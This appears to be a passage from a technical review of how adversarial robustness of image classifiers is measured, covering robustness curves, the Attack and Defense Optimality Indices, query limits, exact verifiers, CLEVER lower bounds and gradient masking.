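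The 90% quantile is finite as long as the attack fails on no more than 10% of the inputs, just as the median is finite up to 50%. Within that limit, the quantile is the same whether each failure counts as infinite or gets the largest distance found, as Siedel and colleagues do. Dropping the failures would lower it slightly, because the remaining list is shorter. In the ten-input example, dropping them doesn't change the quantile, but only because the list is so short.

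### Inputs that the model already misclassifies

Siedel and colleagues assign a distance of 0 to inputs that the model misclassifies before any perturbation, while Zhang and colleagues, Bosman and colleagues, and Kielhöfer and colleagues exclude them. This choice hardly matters when comparing attacks on one model, because every attack is run on the same inputs, but it can change which model appears more robust when comparing models.

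Suppose a second model has the same ten distances as in the example, except that it misclassifies the inputs at 0.2 and 0.4. Leaving these two inputs out raises the mean from 1.0 to 1.175 and the 5% quantile from 0.2 to 0.5, so the second model looks more robust because it makes more mistakes. Counting them as distance 0 instead gives a mean of 0.94, which correctly places the second model below the first.

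The effect could be large in practice. The 12 MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues studied had test accuracies from 75.7% to 99.6%. A better network often classifies the inputs that a weak network gets wrong correctly, but only by a small distance, so leaving those inputs out probably makes the weak network look more robust than it is.

Zeros cause a different problem for the robustness margin. If a model misclassifies more than 5% of its inputs, its 5% quantile is 0 regardless of the other distances, so a model with 94% accuracy would have the same margin as one with 60%. The log-normal method can't use zeros because zero has no logarithm.

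An evaluator who wants to compare margins can restrict the test to inputs that both models classify correctly, and report each model's ordinary accuracy separately. The comparison then uses the same images for both models, and neither model's result improves because of its mistakes. But the shared set shrinks with every model added, and the hardest images are usually dropped first.

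## The case for whole curves and comparison with the best known attack

Accuracy at one budget, a mean and a quantile each omit different information, so some researchers argue that evaluators should publish the whole robustness curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed these curves as a replacement for measurements at single budgets, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used them to compare 15 attacks and 16 defences. Most researchers were slow to adopt them. Of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues examined from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, twelve gave results for only one budget and five covered a wide range.

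### From a list of distances to a curve

A minimum-norm attack needs only one run per input to produce the curve. As Carlini and colleagues describe, the evaluator sorts the distances from smallest to largest and raises the budget from each distance to the next. The curve starts at 100% and falls by 1/n at each distance, where n is the number of inputs. It needs no smoothing because it gives the attack's result on these inputs at every budget.

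A fixed-budget attack gives points on the curve only at the budgets tested. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) avoids this limit by using a binary search to find each image's smallest successful budget. Other papers approximate the curve between points. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), which tests an older kind of classifier, uses seven budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 and joins the points with straight lines, so its area under the curve excludes budgets below 0.05. In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) fit a polynomial to the points. Their fitted curves went above 100% or below 0% when the polynomial's order was below five.

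These approximations can matter when the differences between attacks are small. If an evaluator tests the ten inputs only in steps of 0.5 from 0 to 3 and joins the points with straight lines, the estimated area is 0.95 instead of 1.0. That error is half the difference between the true area and attack A's.

### When curves cross

Risse and colleagues tested small CIFAR-10 networks and found that two models' curves often cross, so one budget isn't enough to rank them. The table converts their error rates under L∞ into robust accuracies.

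| Training method | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Researchers commonly use budgets in this range for CIFAR-10, so a paper could support any of these rankings with a conventional budget.

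Two curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset with two classifiers, one more robust at every budget in the first list and the other more robust at every budget in the second. Their construction uses points on a line and two classifiers that each cut the line at one place and have perfect accuracy on unperturbed data.

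Scionis and colleagues looked for the same problem in published defences by ranking them with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement is probably noise, since each test used 1,000 images and a gap of half a percentage point is only five images. Near the ends of the range of budgets, most models have similar accuracies, so a small difference can change a model's rank.

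But some reversals are too large for that explanation. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 58.9% for one that Maini and colleagues trained against attacks in three norms. At larger budgets, Maini and colleagues' network has the higher robust accuracy.

A curve can also show that a defence was tuned to one budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks, one for MNIST and one for a similar set of clothing pictures, bend at roughly 0.1, the L∞ perturbation size used in training. Training may have pushed the decision boundary just past 0.1 for many images but had little effect on larger perturbations.

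Curves for different attacks on the same model can also cross. Wu and colleagues compared two iterative versions of the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, one with momentum and one without. The version with momentum was better until both were close to 100% success, and then the order reversed.

### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

An attack's curve on its own doesn't show how good the attack is, because a high curve could come from a strong model or a weak search, and the ideal curve is unknown. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) complained that attacks came with "incomparable definitions of optimality" and built 576 attacks from interchangeable parts to look for the worst case.

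Cinà and colleagues chose a simpler reference for *AttackBench*. They run a pool of attacks and, for each input, keep the smallest distance any of them finds. These distances form the attack frontier, whose curve can't lie above that of any attack in the pool or below the ideal curve.

The score compares areas under curves. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the frontier's curve reaches zero, ρ the model's ordinary accuracy, and AUREC the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀. Then

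AOI = (ρ·ε₀ − AUREC of the attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − AUREC of the frontier).

An attack that finds no adversarial examples leaves accuracy at ρ up to ε₀, so the area under its curve is the full rectangle, ρ·ε₀, and its score is 0. An attack that matches the frontier scores 1. Cinà and colleagues call this score local optimality, and Scionis and colleagues call it the Attack Optimality Index (AOI).

The formula printed in *AttackBench* uses ρ(ε₀), the accuracy at budget ε₀, where it should use ordinary accuracy. The frontier's accuracy at ε₀ is zero, so the printed formula would reduce to the attack's area divided by the frontier's, which is higher for worse attacks. The surrounding text describes the correct version.

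In the ten-input example, suppose that the frontier consists of the exact minimum distances. Then ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 2.8.

| Attack | Area up to 2.8 | Calculation | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 1.0 | 1.8/1.8 | 1 |
| A (every distance 10% too large) | 1.072 | 1.728/1.8 | 0.96 |
| B (one distance of 1.5 instead of 0.5) | 1.1 | 1.7/1.8 | 0.944 |
| Smaller of A and B on each input | 1.005 | 1.795/1.8 | 0.997 |

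A and B have the same mean distance, 1.1. A scores higher only because the index caps distances at ε₀, so A's distance of 3.08 on the hardest input counts as 2.8. On a single model, the index therefore ranks attacks by their mean capped distance and gives no special weight to B's large error on one easy input.

The cap also gives failed attacks a finite value, since an input that the attack never flips counts as ε₀. An attack that was exact on the first nine inputs but failed on the hardest would still score 1, because a failure adds the same area as a success at 2.8. If it failed on the input at 1.6 instead, it would score 0.933.

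The rescaling allows scores from different models to be averaged. Cinà and colleagues note that raw areas are a poor basis for comparison because they depend on each model's ordinary accuracy. The average matters because an attack can do well on one model and badly on another. In the extended version of *AttackBench*, an L0 version of PGD scored 91% on a CIFAR-10 network whose defence obscures its gradients, but 42.6% on an adversarially trained one.

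*AttackBench* also includes an undefended CIFAR-10 network, one with a certified defence and a second adversarially trained one, as well as four ImageNet models. No attack matched the frontier on average under any norm, so even the leading attacks missed smaller perturbations that others in the pool found.

Researchers can add a new attack without rerunning the old ones because the benchmark stores every attack's distances. It also stores a code computed from each image to ensure that everyone tests the same images. When a new attack finds smaller perturbations, the benchmark updates the frontier and recalculates all the scores.

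### Equal query limits

Comparing distances is fair only if the attacks were allowed similar amounts of search. Equal numbers of iterations don't guarantee that, because one attack may use one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while another restarts several times or tunes its own settings along the way. Cinà and colleagues therefore limit every attack to 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes.

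A wrapper around the model enforces the limit. Once an attack has used its 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but can't make progress. This avoids changing the attack's code, which could introduce bugs.

The limit also has to be high enough. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compared 10-step and 200-step runs of PGD on 42 encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of features. For 17 of them, robust accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower after 200 steps than after 10. The 10-step score did not predict the size of the drop (rank correlation −0.006), so comparing the encoders at 10 steps was misleading even though they all faced the same attack.

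Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack succeeds more often. They report that gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations at 8/255, although researchers have sometimes needed a million.

### Ensembles within a query limit

Running a whole pool of attacks at full length takes too much compute for most evaluations. Scionis and colleagues asked which combination of attacks comes closest to the frontier for a given amount of compute. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, most of which can also start from five random points. Each attack can also target each of the nine most likely wrong labels. A single run can use up to 1,000 queries, and they compute the frontier by running everything to that limit.

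They divided the queries greedily. At each step, they gave more queries, in multiples of 100, to the run that raised the average AOI most per extra query.

How much an attack adds in this procedure depends on which attacks are already included. In the ten-input example, B is the weaker attack, but adding it to A raises the score from 0.96 to 0.997, because B is exact on nine inputs and A covers the one that B gets wrong. Greedy selection may miss the best combination, but there are far too many possible allocations to check them all.

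Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They chose the allocations on 17 models and kept the other 13 for testing. The average AOI differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the allocations weren't merely fitted to the first group. They built ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the one before, and compared them with AutoAttack on the 13 test models.

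| Result on the 13 test models | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on which 4,000 queries match or exceed AutoAttack's AOI | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| The same with 8,000 queries | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| The same with 12,000 queries | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| AutoAttack's mean AOI | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Mean AOI with 12,000 queries | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The advantage is clearest under L2 and smallest under L∞, the norm that AutoAttack's users test most. At AutoAttack's usual budgets, the largest ensemble did at least as well on 28 of the 39 combinations of model and norm, but on only five of the 13 models under L∞. On AOI, it did at least as well on 35 of the 39 combinations.

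An evaluator using these ensembles can also stop early, because extra queries can lower a model's measured curve but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 network whose L∞ curve after 4,000 queries already lay below an established defence's curve after 12,000. The evaluator could therefore reject the new network after a third of the queries.

### The Defense Optimality Index

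Scionis and colleagues built a similar score for defences. For each image, they take the largest attack distance that any tested model achieves. These distances form the defence frontier, and the Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, is

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier's curve.

Suppose one model has distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 on three images, and another has 0.3 on all of them. The frontier's distances are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The mean distances are 0.5 for the first model, 0.3 for the second and 0.533 for the frontier, so the two models have DOIs of 0.94 and 0.56.

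The models share the same denominator, so ranking them by DOI is the same as ranking them by mean attack distance. The index doesn't require choosing a budget, but like the mean, it is sensitive to a few hard inputs. In the three-image example, an attacker with a budget of 0.25 flips one image on the first model and none on the second, yet the first model has a much higher score.

DOI and AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 rank the top CIFAR-10 networks under L∞ differently. A network by Gowal and colleagues has the highest DOI, at 87.7%, followed by networks by Cui and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, at about 84%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the latter two lead with 67.8% each, and the Gowal network has 66.5%. The Gowal network's curve must therefore cross both of the other curves, probably above 8/255.

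The evaluator still has to choose a norm. Gowal and colleagues' network ranks 13th of 20 under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. Risse and colleagues show that changing the norm only rescales the distances on a linear classifier's curve, by a factor that depends on its weights. With weights of 3 and 4, every L2 distance is 7/5 of the L∞ distance. Two linear classifiers can have different factors, so their order may change with the norm, and their curves may cross under one norm but not another.

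### How much the indices depend on the pool

An AOI of 99% means the attack came close to the best result in the pool, which may be far from the true minimum. The pool used by Scionis and colleagues contains only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that it can't fairly test defences that obscure their gradients.

A new attack can also change the old scores considerably. Suppose the best known distance for the hardest of the ten inputs is 2.8, and a new attack then flips that input at 1.6. The cut-off falls to 1.6, and the AOI drops from 0.96 to 0.922 for A and from 0.944 to 0.861 for B, even though neither attack has changed. If the hardest input's minimum were 28 instead, A would score 0.997 and B 0.996. One very robust input can push every score close to 1, so a difference of a few thousandths between two attacks isn't necessarily small.

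The DOI is steadier in this respect, because adding a defence to the pool may lower the other defences' scores but can't change their order. Stronger attacks could change the order, though it stayed the same from 4,000 to 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset.

The comparison with AutoAttack has another weakness. AutoAttack doesn't return minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. Where a curve falls steeply and then flattens, those lines lie above it, which makes the area too large and AutoAttack's score too low. If the distances followed an exponential distribution, joining the nine deciles would lower the AOI by about 0.1 percentage points in a test of 1,000 images. The error could be much larger beyond the last decile.

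That could matter under L∞, where the average gap is only about 0.3 points. It might also help explain why the largest ensemble beats or matches AutoAttack on ten models by AOI but on only five at the usual budget. The L2 result is much safer, since the average gap is 2.4 points and the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the usual budget.

The largest ensemble took 12,000 queries per image, while the ten runs behind each AutoAttack curve probably took around 40,000. The AutoAttack figure is an estimate based on the attack's query count at the usual budgets, which is nearly proportional to the share of images it fails to flip and reached about 7,000 per image on one test model.

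### Budgets that an attacker may never use

Like the mean distance, these areas count budgets that a particular attacker can't use. This can change which network looks better, as it does for the two L2 networks whose curves cross. Wang and colleagues' network is 12 points ahead at a budget of 0.5, but Maini and colleagues' has a slightly higher DOI, at 60.4% against 59.5%. Someone defending against perturbations of up to 0.5 should choose Wang and colleagues' network despite its lower DOI.

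Wu and colleagues would measure the area only over a stated range that suits the attacker. They give the example of an intrusion detection system, where an attacker has to keep the perturbations small while security staff are watching but can use larger ones when nobody is.

The data also limit the useful range of perturbation budgets. Risse and colleagues measured the L∞ distance between the closest pair of images with different labels in each of several datasets. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs. A classifier has to trade accuracy against robustness once the budget reaches half this distance, rather than the full distance they use, because the image midway between the pair is then within the budget of both. Half the distance is 0.035 for the traffic signs, or about nine grey levels, so a budget of 0.3, which is standard for MNIST,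 would make no sense there.

Measuring the area under the curve only up to a chosen budget brings back some of the arbitrariness that curves were supposed to remove, but the area is less sensitive to that choice than robust accuracy is. In the ten-input example, raising the budget from 0.95 to 1.0 lowers robust accuracy from 40% to 30% but increases the area only from 0.72 to 0.74.

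## How close measured distances come to the true minimum

Means, quantiles and curves built from attack distances describe a model accurately only if the attacks come close to the true minimum. Researchers can usually compute that minimum only for small networks, so they use the attack frontier as a substitute.

### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

A ReLU network consists of additions, multiplications by constants and the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether any perturbation within a budget flips such a network's label is NP-complete. Checking a proposed perturbation takes only one run of the network. But a method that always found one quickly could also be used to solve every other problem in the class NP quickly, and nobody has found such a method.

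The proof turns a logic puzzle into an attack. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, gives a formula with true-or-false variables and asks whether any assignment makes it true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU network can compute each part of the formula:

- NOT a is 1 − a.
- a AND b is ReLU(a + b − 1).
- a OR b is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

Suppose every pixel is either 0 or 1 and the starting image makes the formula false. With an L∞ budget of 1, the attacker can reach any image, so a perturbation that flips the label exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Marro and Lombardi extend the result to the other Lp norms and to attacks with a chosen target label. Computing the minimum distance is at least as hard, because anyone who knows it can decide whether an attack exists within any given budget.

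The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out exact answers for particular networks. Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely training is to produce them.

### How solvers find it on small networks

Each ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs 0. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear and the smallest L∞ perturbation is easy to compute. The problem is difficult because 72 ReLUs have 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, combinations of states.

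A mixed-integer solver represents each state with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the perturbation size. It then splits the problem by fixing some of the states. If the lower bound for a group of combinations exceeds the smallest perturbation found so far, the solver can discard the group.

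Other programs, called complete verifiers, check whether any perturbation within a given budget flips the label. Repeating this query at different budgets narrows down the minimum distance, but one query may take seconds and another may reach the time limit. Bosman and colleagues therefore use k-binary search, which runs k queries at once. With k = 2, the verifier might test budgets of 0.13 and 0.27 together. If it finds a flip at 0.13, the query at 0.27 is unnecessary. If it proves that 0.27 is safe, then 0.13 is safe too.

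The search covered 200 budgets from 0.001 to 0.399 on the 12 MNIST networks whose distances mostly fitted a log-normal distribution. Each query had a one-hour limit. The table gives averages per training image.

| Queries at once | Queries started | Elapsed time | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 11.8 | 1.9 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 8 | 28.5 | 1.2 hours | 7.6 hours |
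| 16 | 22.5 | 1.6 hours | 4.3 hours |

Sixteen queries took longer than eight, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to each query having a smaller share of memory. All the versions gave the same distances. If the verifier proves that 0.003 is safe and finds a flip at 0.005, the researchers record 0.003, so their distances are slightly too small.

### The 2017 ground-truth study

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, made an early comparison between the distances an attack finds and the true minimum. They took ten MNIST images and tried to turn each into the nine other digits. Their network had about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy, and they trained a second version on attacked images. For each of the 90 cases, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, then used a verifier called Reluplex to search for smaller perturbations that also worked,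 until the interval containing the minimum was narrower than 0.001.

| Network and norm | Cases finished | Mean attack distance | Mean minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

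The improvements are averages over individual cases, so they differ from the ratios of the two means. Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from the row with only six finished cases. They also didn't test L2, the norm the attack was designed for.

The cases Reluplex finished may not be typical. On the ordinary network under L∞, the mean attack distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished cases and 0.063 for all 90, so it was about 0.078 for the other 52. Reluplex mostly solved the cases nearest the boundary, and the attack's error on the rest is unknown.

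Many individual errors were larger than the averages, with the true minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the attack distance. The errors clustered by image. For one picture of a 9, the exact search improved on the attack by 21% to 47%, depending on the target label. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. A small initial step towards the true solution corrected this, but random steps didn't help much, so restarting an attack from random points may not remove the error.

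### Seven attacks against an exact solver

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger test under L∞. They used about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained three architectures per dataset in three ways: normally, on images attacked with PGD, and on PGD-attacked images with extra steps that make a network easier to verify. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. Networks this small classify photographs poorly, and the normally trained ones got only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images right.

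Their pool consisted of the Basic Iterative Method (repeated fast-gradient steps), Brendel-Bethge, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method, PGD and uniform random noise. For each image, they kept the smallest distance across the seven attacks and compared it with the exact minimum from MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver. They ran the pool with slow, thorough settings and again with faster ones.

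| Dataset and settings | Mean overestimate | Images within 1/255 of the minimum | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, thorough | 4.09% | 79.8% | 0.992 |
| MNIST, faster | 4.65% | 77.8% | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, thorough | 2.21% | 98.4% | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, faster | 2.04% | 98.7% | 0.998 |

The thorough process, including the solver and test runs, took about 45,000 processor-core hours. The faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer and were almost as accurate.

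R² measures how well a straight line relates the attack distances to the exact ones. With an R² of 1, an evaluator could correct every attack distance perfectly, for example by dividing by 1.1 if the attack always overestimated by 10%. An R² of 0.992 leaves a typical error of about 9% of the distances' standard deviation, because √0.008 ≈ 0.09. The correction therefore works well across a test set but can still be noticeably wrong for an input very close to the boundary.

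For the CIFAR-10 results, the mean overestimate is a better guide than the share of images within 1/255 of the true minimum, which makes the results look better than they are. On one of those networks, the plotted distances only go up to about 0.03, so an error of one grey level, or 0.004, can be a large fraction of the distance.

Dropping the fast gradient sign method and random noise from the pool of seven attacks changed the mean R² by no more than about 0.001. A pool of only the Basic Iterative Method, Brendel-Bethge and Carlini-Wagner reached 0.988 on MNIST with thorough settings, but 0.935 on CIFAR-10.

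These errors are smaller than the 12% in the 2017 study, probably in part because when one attack in the pool gets stuck in a bad local minimum, another can find a smaller perturbation. A single attack's error could therefore be larger. Marro and Lombardi also excluded cases where the solver didn't establish the exact minimum (on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10), and attacks may do worse on those. They published the exact and attack results as a dataset, UG100, so researchers can compare a new attack's results with known minima.

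### Lower bounds from gradients

A lower bound on the true minimum would limit how much an attack could overestimate it, even if the exact minimum is unknown. If no perturbation smaller than 0.18 can flip a label and an attack flips it at 0.20, the attack's distance is at most 11% too large.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive such a bound from how fast the scores can change. Let g be the predicted label's lead over one rival, and let L be the largest gradient norm of g within a radius R of the image. The lead can't fall faster than L per unit of distance, so

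d(x) ≥ min(g(x)/L, R),

with the smallest result over all the rivals. As with the linear classifier, the gradient takes the partner norm q. For that classifier the gradient norm is 5 everywhere and the lead is 1, so the bound is 0.2, exactly the minimum.

The bound is looser on a curved boundary. In the earlier example with the score x₂ − x₁² and the image (0.2, 0.8), the lead is 0.76 and the gradient norm is √(1 + 4x₁²). Within a radius of 0.6, x₁ is at most 0.8 and the norm is at most 1.89, which gives a lower bound of 0.40, compared with a true minimum of 0.587.

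Finding the largest gradient norm exactly is impractical for a deep network. Multiplying together a limit for each layer gives a valid value of L, but often one so large that the bound is nearly useless. Weng and colleagues instead estimate L by sampling, in a method called CLEVER. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) sets out the steps:

1. Pick random points within radius R of the image, in batches.
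2. Calculate the gradient norm of the lead at each point and keep the largest in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a finite upper end, to these maxima.
4. Use the upper end as the estimate of L, and divide the lead by it.
5. Repeat for every rival label and keep the smallest result.

CLEVER runs on large ImageNet networks, and Weng and colleagues found that its scores broadly agree with attack distances. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still includes it among the ways to estimate the Lipschitz constant L. But sampling can miss the steepest point, which makes the estimate of L too small, and the supposed lower bound may then be above the true minimum.

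### How often CLEVER fails

Siedel and colleagues checked CLEVER scores against their attack distances for the same 500 CIFAR-10 images. Any score above the attack distance is wrong, because the attack has found a smaller perturbation that flips the label. The table shows their L2 results as the number of sampled gradients increases.

| Samples per batch × batches | Standard model: wrong scores | Time | Augmented model: wrong scores | Time |
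|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 37.3% | 0.3 hours | 36.4% | 0.2 hours |
| 20 × 10 | 26.3% | 0.4 hours | 25.8% | 0.7 hours |
| 100 × 50 | 20.3% | 1.9 hours | 18.5% | 3.2 hours |
| 1,024 × 500 | 15.3% | 18.6 hours | 17.5% | 32.5 hours |

For the augmented model, the last hundredfold increase in samples lowered the error rate by only one percentage point. Under L∞, even the largest setting gave a wrong score for 54% of that model's images, and the mean score of 0.0128 was above the mean attack distance of 0.0102. The true failure rates may be higher, because a score between the true minimum and the attack distance is also wrong, but this check can't detect it.

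Under L1, CLEVER's scores for the standard model were instead too low. The mean score was 0.18, compared with a mean attack distance of 3.66, and many images scored 0.

Siedel and colleagues suspect that the augmented model did so badly because its training included random noise. This may make the network smooth at random points, the only kind CLEVER samples, but leave steep directions that an attack can find. They conclude that a reliable lower bound needs a verification method with a guarantee.

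### An error bound near the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the error of a very simple L2 attack instead. It calculates the gradient once, at the original image, and follows that straight line to the boundary. If the distance along the line is t, they prove that for images close enough to the boundary

t/ρ < d(x) ≤ t,

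where ρ is a constant between √2 and 2. The proof relies on two facts about a smooth boundary. Near it, the gradient at the image points almost the same way as the gradient at the closest boundary point, and a small enough piece of the boundary is almost flat. A smaller ρ gives a tighter bound but shrinks the region where it holds. Their analysis singles out ρ ≈ 1.461 as a good compromise.

In the curved example, the line meets the boundary at t = 0.651. If the image is within the region, the minimum lies between 0.446 and 0.651. The true minimum is 0.587, which falls in that range.

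The size of the region where the bound holds depends on the smallest gradient and the greatest curvature around the boundary, which are hard to calculate for a deep network. Brau and colleagues estimated the size from test images, using the distance found by a slow attack similar to Carlini-Wagner in place of the true minimum. For their CIFAR-10 network, the estimated region extends 0.13 from the boundary, but the mean distance under the slow attack was 0.49, so the bound covers only inputs that are already fragile.

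They then tried to violate the bound with four attacks limited to perturbations of size t/1.461. No attack succeeded inside the estimated region on MNIST or traffic signs, but one succeeded on one CIFAR-10 image and another on one clothing image. These exceptions don't disprove the theorem, because the estimated region was probably too large, but an evaluator can't treat the estimate as a guarantee.

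### Gradient masking

All these errors can become much larger when a model's gradients don't help an attack find adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, describes gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. The model's designer may cause these problems deliberately or by accident.

His example puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding each pixel up to the next multiple of 1/255. This barely changes the classifier, but the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere because the staircase is flat between jumps. In the two-pixel linear example, DeepFool's perturbation of 0.204 still flips the label after the rounding, but DeepFool could no longer find it because its formula would divide by a gradient of zero.

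CLEVER fails in the same way, because it samples only zero gradients and so treats the network as constant and therefore highly robust. Its theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp, so narrow that random samples almost never land on it. Ordinary floating-point rounding can also turn a small gradient into zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

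An evaluator who knows about the staircase can remove it before measuring. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) discusses defences based on masking and adds a second-order score, which also uses the rate at which the gradient changes. That rate is also zero on a flat step, so the evaluator has to remove the staircase for this score too.

Partial masking is harder to notice. The attack may still flip every image, but at distances larger than the true minimum, so a 100% success rate does not rule out masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and argues for a metric to compare its extent across networks. Without one, evaluators who suspect masking have to design a stronger attack for the particular model, which is slow, and it is often not obvious how to do it.

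Running more attacks doesn't solve the problem if they all depend on the same gradients, and every attack in Marro and Lombardi's pool except random noise uses them. Their straight-line correction would also fail on a model with masked gradients, because the attacks could overestimate the minimum distance by far more than they did on the networks used to fit the line.

Exact solvers are not affected by gradient masking because they work from the network's weights and don't follow its gradients. Carlini and colleagues used them to check whether adversarial training actually moves the decision boundary. In the 35 L∞ cases that Reluplex solved on the networks with and without adversarial training, the mean minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack distances gave a factor of 4.3, so masking did not explain the improvement. In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training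 reduced the minimum distance, by 12.8% on average.

They suggest testing other defences on small networks in the same way. A defence that fails on a small network is unlikely to work on a large one, but success on a small network doesn't prove it will work on a large one.

### What is known about large networks

Bosman and colleagues state that current verifiers don't scale to state-of-the-art networks, and their results show how quickly verifiers stop finding the exact minimum. They use "verification gap" for the interval between the largest budget proved safe and the smallest budget with a known flip.

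| Network | Training | Inputs with no query solved | Mean gap on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected | Ordinary | 0% | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Ordinary | 29.8% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Adversarial (PGD) | 61.7% | 0.023 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | Ordinary | 0% | 0.016 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | Adversarial (PGD) | 0% | 0.048 |

The MNIST gap is as small as the spacing of the tested budgets allows. The last gap is about 12 grey levels, wider than the standard budget of 8/255. Adversarial training generally made verification slower in these tests, but in 2017 Reluplex finished more often on the adversarially trained network. Carlini and colleagues could not explain the 2017 result, so it is unclear which pattern depends on the solver and which on the networks.

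For larger networks, most of the available evidence can prove that an attack's distances are far from the minimum, but not that they are close to it. On Brau and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a 32-layer ResNet, the mean L2 distance was 0.72 for DeepFool and 0.49 for the slow attack, so DeepFool's mean was at least 47% too high. The L2 results of Scionis and colleagues likewise show that AutoAttack missed successful perturbations.

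Extrapolating the 2% to 12% errors from small networks to these models gives only a rough guide, and masking could make it badly wrong. If the errors are similar, a 5% difference between two large models' mean distances could easily come from attack error. Attack error is much less likely to explain the twofold difference that Siedel and colleagues measured between their standard and augmented models, because the attacks would have to overestimate the augmented model's distances by at least 100%.

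## What the spread of distances says about an attack's precision

There is a reasonable argument for calling an attack precise if its distances vary little from one input to the next. On a given model and set of inputs, the minimum distances are fixed, and so is their variance. If two attacks run on the same inputs and one returns more scattered distances, the difference in spread can only come from the attacks' errors.

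The argument is strongest when an attack's excess distance is uncorrelated with the minimum distance. The variance of the distances an attack finds is then the sum of the two variances, so the attack with the lowest total variance also has the most consistent errors. Researchers could rank attacks this way without knowing the minimum distances, which would be very useful for large networks.

In a case that seems to fit, Siedel and colleagues ran several attacks from ART on the same 20 CIFAR-10 images and measured the distances under L∞. The distances from the elastic-net attack, DeepFool and the related NewtonFool varied widely from image to image and were often large. HopSkipJump and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner did much better. The images can't explain the difference, since they were the same for every attack.

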